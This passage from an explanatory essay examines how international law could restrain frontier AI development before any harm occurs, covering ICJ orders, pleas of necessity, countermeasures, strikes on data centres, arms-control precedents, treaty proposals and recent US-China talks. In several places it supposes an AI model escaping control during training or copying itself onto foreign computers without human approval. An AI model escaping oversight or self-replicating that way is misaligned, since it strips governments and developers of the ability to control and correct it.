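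The General Assembly could get around the lack of consent by asking for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The opinion might settle whether the duty of prevention covers AI. But the climate opinion took 28 months, and an opinion on AI would not order the United States to do anything.

### Orders while a case continues

Even if the United States consented, a full judgment might come years after the training finished. The case over the pulp mill in Uruguay took almost four years. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent, the chance of one during a case that long would be 3.9 per cent.

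The ICJ can act sooner by ordering provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. It must first find that it probably has jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are at least plausible, and that the measures would protect those rights. It must also find a real and imminent risk that irreparable prejudice will occur before the final judgment. The Gambia obtained such an order about ten weeks after it sued. Over ten weeks, the same 1 per cent yearly risk is about 0.2 per cent.

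Extinction would be irreparable, but whether a small chance of it is "imminent" is less clear. In several recent cases the judges have treated a matter as urgent if the damaging act could "occur at any moment" before judgment. This test suits a one-time risk fairly well, because Nigeria wouldn't have to predict when a model would escape.

But the judges also want evidence that the risk is real. In July 2006 they refused to halt construction of the Uruguayan mills while the case continued, partly because the mills would not start operating for more than a year. Training a model could be like building a mill if the danger began only when customers used the model. But if the model could escape during training, waiting until its release would be too late. Nigeria would have to prove that such an escape was possible, and the judges have never said how small a probability can count as a real risk.

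The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can act quickly. In March 1999, Germany asked it to prevent Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The court issued an order the next day, but Arizona executed him within hours. In 2001, the ICJ held that its provisional measures are legally binding and that the United States had breached the order in LaGrand's case.

### Hungary's plea of necessity

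A worried government might give up on the courts and break one of its own obligations instead. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If a treaty obliged the Dutch government to let American chipmakers buy these machines, the government could break the treaty by stopping the sales to slow down dangerous AI.

The Dutch could plead necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and the state making the plea must not have helped create the emergency.

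The leading case concerns two dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared for wildlife and Budapest's drinking water, and it later pleaded "ecological necessity". In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea.

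The judges held that serious uncertainty could not by itself establish a peril, and that "imminent" meant much more than possible. They accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is shown to be "certain and inevitable", but Hungary's evidence fell well short of this. Hungary also had other options, such as purifying river water for Budapest or adding gravel to the riverbed, even though purification would have cost more. And it had helped to cause the situation, having asked for the work to be speeded up only months before stopping it.

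The Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. Hungary could therefore get the proof it needed only by building the works it feared. Requiring such proof was acceptable for the dams because they were survivable. For AI, nobody can prevent a danger once it is certain and inevitable, and almost no advocate of a halt claims that much certainty.

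In 2001 the Commission accepted that some uncertainty about the future doesn't rule out a plea of necessity, if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the danger. The Dutch government would have a better chance under this reading. It would still have to show that it had no lawful alternative, and it might have to compensate the American companies because, as Hungary itself conceded, a state whose breach is excused by necessity may still have to pay for the damage.

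### Countermeasures without an injury

The Dutch could instead defend the same export ban as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to press another state to stop breaking the law. A countermeasure requires a prior breach by the other state, but not an imminent peril. If the Dutch were wrong that the United States was violating its duty of prevention, they would be acting unlawfully themselves.

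The International Law Commission's Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with "the injury suffered", but it also refers to the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. A countermeasure can therefore probably be proportionate before any harm occurs, although a literal reader might conclude that the injury is then zero and no response is allowed.

A 1978 arbitration supports the broader reading. France had prevented Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris, and the United States moved in response to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the American response, though it was economically harsher, because the dispute involved an important principle of air transport policy as well as money. A threat to everyone's lives is surely more important than a change of aircraft.

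Countermeasures have limits, however. After Hungary abandoned the dams, Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version and diverted most of the Danube's water. The ICJ held that this was not a lawful countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

Before imposing the export ban, the Dutch government would have to ask the United States to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It could skip the announcement and the offer for urgent measures needed to protect its rights. It would have to lift the ban if the breach ended and the dispute was before a court with power to bind both sides.

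The rules on countermeasures are for injured states. The International Law Commission explained in a draft commentary that an injured state takes countermeasures to make the responsible state meet its obligations. The 2001 articles leave open whether an uninjured state may do the same for a duty owed to all. A country whose entire population was at risk could reasonably claim to be injured, but no court has tested that claim for harm that hasn't happened yet.

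The greater problem is that few countries have anything to withhold. Nigeria makes no machines that chip companies depend on. It could lawfully expel American diplomats or refuse to cooperate on other matters even if the United States had breached no duty, but neither step is likely to change American AI policy.

### From the *Caroline* to data centres

Countermeasures may not involve force. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". This wording seems to require harm first, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait until it is attacked.

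Those who think a state need not wait to be attacked usually rely on the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada, and set it on fire. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than that need justified. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

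Training an AI model would not meet this test. The danger might be years away, so other governments would have time to deliberate. There may also be no attack to defend against, because a company that loses control of its model by accident isn't attacking anyone.

President George W. Bush's administration wanted a looser test. In its national security strategy of September 2002, it argued that the United States should act against gathering threats even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Three weeks later Bush said of Iraq's suspected weapons that "we cannot wait for the final proof", which he said could be a mushroom cloud. This reasoning uncomfortably resembles the case for constraining AI before it causes harm. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, and American inspectors later concluded that the country had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

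Most governments did not accept preventive war as lawful. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's Attorney General, advised before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that international law recognised no right to use force against a danger that was not imminent. The Security Council also condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor still under construction. That bombing is probably the closest precedent for an attack on a data centre.

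Critics of pre-harm duties fear that AI could revive the doctrine. If the law lets a government call a training run an unlawful threat to humanity, the government may find it easier to justify a missile strike on the data centre as self-defence. Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes concerned data centres that defied an international agreement, but others expect states to act without one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a balance in which rivals sabotage any country's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and later possibly with strikes on data centres.

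A duty on one state doesn't give other states a right to use force. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ held that states must try to prevent genocide, but that each may act only within the limits of international law. If that limit applies even to preventing genocide, it would be hard to argue that a state's duty to regulate AI permits others to bomb it for failing to do so.

This is right as a matter of law, though Iraq shows that the two can be hard to separate in practice. Britain and the United States formally justified the invasion by Iraq's breach of its disarmament duties, not by preventive self-defence. They argued that the breach revived the Security Council's authorisation of force from 1990. A breach of a duty before harm was therefore part of the argument for war. The duty of prevention comes with no such authorisation, but a government looking for a pretext might still cite it. A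 clear ban on unilateral force in any future rule on AI would make that harder. An attack on a data centre could also be more dangerous than the model it was meant to stop, if the country that owned the data centre had nuclear weapons.

### The Security Council

A UN panel set up after the invasion of Iraq concluded in 2004 that a state with good evidence for preventive military action should present that evidence to the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can act before anyone has been hurt if it finds a "threat to the peace". It can order sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member must carry out its binding decisions. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the Council could apply the term to an AI system.

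The UN Security Council has used its power to bind all states against a danger that had not materialised. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required them to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, although no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. The Council could adopt a similar resolution in an afternoon, obliging every country to license large AI training runs, including countries that would never sign a treaty.

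The UN Security Council would need nine of its 15 votes to act, with none of the five permanent members voting against. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council can't act against either without its consent. A state must sometimes abstain from voting on its own dispute, but not when the vote is on binding measures under Chapter VII.

The veto also weakens the courts, because a state that wins at the ICJ can ask only the Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so in 1986 after winning its case against the United States, which vetoed the resolution.

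Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it. Nigeria could use that debate to accuse the United States of gambling with Nigerian lives and might win a large majority for a resolution, but the resolution could only recommend that the training stop.

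## Treaties concluded before the harm

Nigeria's complaint would be much stronger if the United States had already signed a treaty on frontier AI. The treaty could set out what a careful government has to do, let inspectors into data centres, and give a court the power to settle disputes. Neither government could object that it had never consented. But they would have to sign the treaty before AI caused the harm it was meant to prevent, and governments have seldom signed treaties that early.

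### Lasers built to blind

By the early 1990s engineers knew how to make a portable laser that could permanently blind a soldier a kilometre or more away. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising one at arms fairs, and the American army planned to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sights. On 13 October that year, governments meeting in Vienna banned the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

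The governments that agreed to ban blinding laser weapons had good evidence of what such weapons would do. Doctors had studied eyes injured in accidents with ordinary lasers, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years bringing medical and military experts together. No army was known to have blinded soldiers in battle with a laser made for the purpose, so only smaller harms, such as these accidents, had occurred. The Red Cross described the agreement as the first since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to prohibit a weapon before it was used on the battlefield.

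Armies gave up very little. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, destroy optical equipment and dazzle people temporarily, even if this blinded somebody as a side effect, and soldiers could still disable enemies with rifles. The treaty defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. But it doesn't ban making or keeping the weapons, and it provides no inspectors. Governments could accept this because secretly breaking the ban would have gained them little.

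### Bombs in orbit

In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hinted that the rockets that had carried cosmonauts could carry bombs instead. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii and damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. In the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, governments agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space.

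Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown that nuclear weapons were dangerous. It was less clear whether a bomb in orbit was worth having. American officials had concluded that it would cost more than a ground-based missile, be less accurate and be harder to control. The Outer Space Treaty did not restrict American or Soviet ground-based missiles, even though long-range missiles pass through space on the way to their targets.

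The treaty allows governments to visit each other's bases on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect satellites. The United States relied on its own tracking stations. It could tolerate some doubt because a few hidden bombs in orbit would not have changed the balance between two countries with hundreds of missiles each.

The Soviet Union soon came close to breaking the rule by testing a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a full circuit of the Earth. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in November 1967 that this did not break the treaty, and the Soviet Union kept such missiles in service until 1983. A more serious challenge came in 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

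### The ozone agreements

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention was adopted. Springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, a drop no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or the Sun. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol agreed to leave the unexplained hole out of their calculations and relied on forecasts of a slower, worldwide loss. They concluded the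 treaty on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown through the hole announced that ozone was low exactly where a chlorine compound was abundant.

The governments acted before they knew the cause of the worst damage, but they already had measurements of ozone loss and a theory that 13 years of argument had not refuted. No one could identify any victims.

The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999. This was a sacrifice, but a small one for most companies. DuPont, the largest producer, got only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and thought it could develop substitutes within several years. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein, who compared these figures with those for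 climate change, pointed out that the United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone.

Governments report their production and trade every year, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member, so they could strengthen a weak first agreement.

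### Why these treaties were possible

In all three cases, governments could name what they were restricting, whether it was a type of weapon or a list of chemicals. They had a substitute for it or could expect one soon. They could also accept imperfect checks, because a violator would either gain little or eventually leave evidence in the atmosphere.

The scientific evidence varied much more; it was overwhelming for nuclear weapons but incomplete for ozone. A smaller harm preceded each treaty, if eye injuries from ordinary lasers count, so in no case did governments act on theory alone.

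Three treaties are weak evidence for a general rule. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept military bases off an almost empty continent, and the 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed would bring the total to five. But governments reached an agreement in all five cases, and a fair test would include attempts that failed.

Early agreements seem to last best when what they forbid stays unattractive. Two bans from the Hague peace conference of 1899 failed. Governments there banned dropping explosives from balloons or similar new devices for five years, before anyone had flown an aeroplane. When they considered renewing the ban in 1907, aircraft looked useful, and France and Germany were among the powers that refused. An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911. The 1899 conference also banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released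 chlorine at Ypres, Belgium, from cylinders, so its defenders could argue that it had not fired any shells.

### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI is extremely attractive. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but advanced models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A treaty that limited only new models would let customers keep using existing ones and preserve many of the benefits, but the companies would lose the future products their investors are paying for. Nobody has a safe substitute with the same abilities.

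Governments also see military value in the most powerful AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Soviet Union and the United States were at least as hostile to each other in 1967 as the United States and China are now, but neither expected to win a war by putting bombs in orbit. If both sides expect the most powerful AI to decide who dominates, they have much less reason to forgo it. They would have more reason if both believed that whoever built it would lose control of it, because then neither could win.

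Checking compliance would be difficult but perhaps possible. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, but inspectors would have to find them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times. Inspectors who visited only the data centres in China with legally bought chips would miss about 40 per cent of that computing power. New American restrictions may reduce both the renting and the smuggling.

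Some of the tools for enforcing those restrictions could also help a treaty. On 1 December, the Hong Kong news outlet HK01 reported in *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* that Amodei was campaigning for several export laws, one of which would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location. China would probably see this feature as a weapon against its industry unless American chips used in the United States had it too.

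Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for, since the same machines can answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model. A trained model also leaves no trace in the air for a distant laboratory to measure. Cheating would matter more than it did with orbital bombs, because a single hidden training run could be enough for a terminal harm, while one hidden warhead would have made little difference in 1967.

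### Four proposals for AI

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Its restrictions would apply before any harm occurred, once development used more than a set amount of computing power. The developer could then continue only under close oversight, with audits of its models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

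Governments would find this easier to accept than a general halt, because development could continue where the auditors were satisfied. However, an institute might have to stop a company that its own government considered vital to national security, based on tests that can rarely prove a danger. The threshold would also need frequent revision, as domestic thresholds do.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. Governments would gather every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into registered sites.

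The limit of 16 chips would prevent someone hiding a cluster just under it from quickly training a forbidden model. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That protection would weaken as researchers found ways to train models with less computation, so the agreement would also ban such research.

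The most vulnerable part of the proposal is its ban on research into new training methods. Inspectors can count chips, but a new method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, so governments would have to watch scientists to enforce the ban. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is less specific. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 and asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never be allowed to do. Their examples include AI launching nuclear weapons and copying itself without human approval. Particular uses and capabilities would trigger a duty to prohibit them.

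An agreement like this could attract governments that reject a limit on computing power, and the laser treaty shows that a narrow prohibition can work. But the call leaves governments to choose the lines and decide how to test for a breach, the two questions they are most likely to disagree on. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. It is only weeks away, and President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

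The Strategic Foresight Group's compact, published in July 2026, includes the international exchange for incident reports. A near miss would trigger a report, so reports would come earlier than under the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. Governments would give up less than under a halt, but a report alone doesn't stop anything. Governments might also disclose an escape but withhold the technical details, because information that helps others prevent the next escape could also help a rival improve its own models or attack a competitor's.

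### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Even before any harm occurs, the convention's parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

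The convention would do little to prevent a terminal harm. It excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. It generally doesn't cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model could therefore escape during training before the convention required anyone to assess it. Members may also deal with private companies in other ways instead of applying the convention's rules to them directly. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't bind a country to carry out the convention's duties. China has not signed.

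The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, but it has not started negotiating limits on frontier AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel, whose yearly reports are meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Nigeria can attend these meetings and object to what American companies are doing, which it can't do in talks between Washington and Beijing. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

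### The American and Chinese talks

The two countries with most of the frontier developers are talking to each other separately. Chinese and American officials held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (Officials from the two countries had in fact discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the previous American administration.)

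After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later in September, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the dialogue would be in November, while the White House said by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

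That was still unclear on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel is therefore tied to an event, a serious incident, but lacks the other parts of a working trigger. If an American model escaped and copied itself onto Chinese computers, officials in Washington could warn Beijing within minutes or decide that the incident didn't qualify.

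Bessent had broader plans for the dialogue. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. Shared testing methods would help with almost any later treaty, because the parties would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

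Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

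This rule would precede the harm from one of the most dangerous uses of AI, but it is much looser than the laser treaty, which defines blindness. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

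Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, AI mistakes would keep killing people until a catastrophic error forced governments to reconsider. He wants governments to work out in detail, before that happens, how such errors could start or escalate a war.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the dialogue's next round was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the meeting took place, so it may have been postponed or held without publicity, and there is no known result. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with the chip restrictions and new American tariffs on China under discussion.
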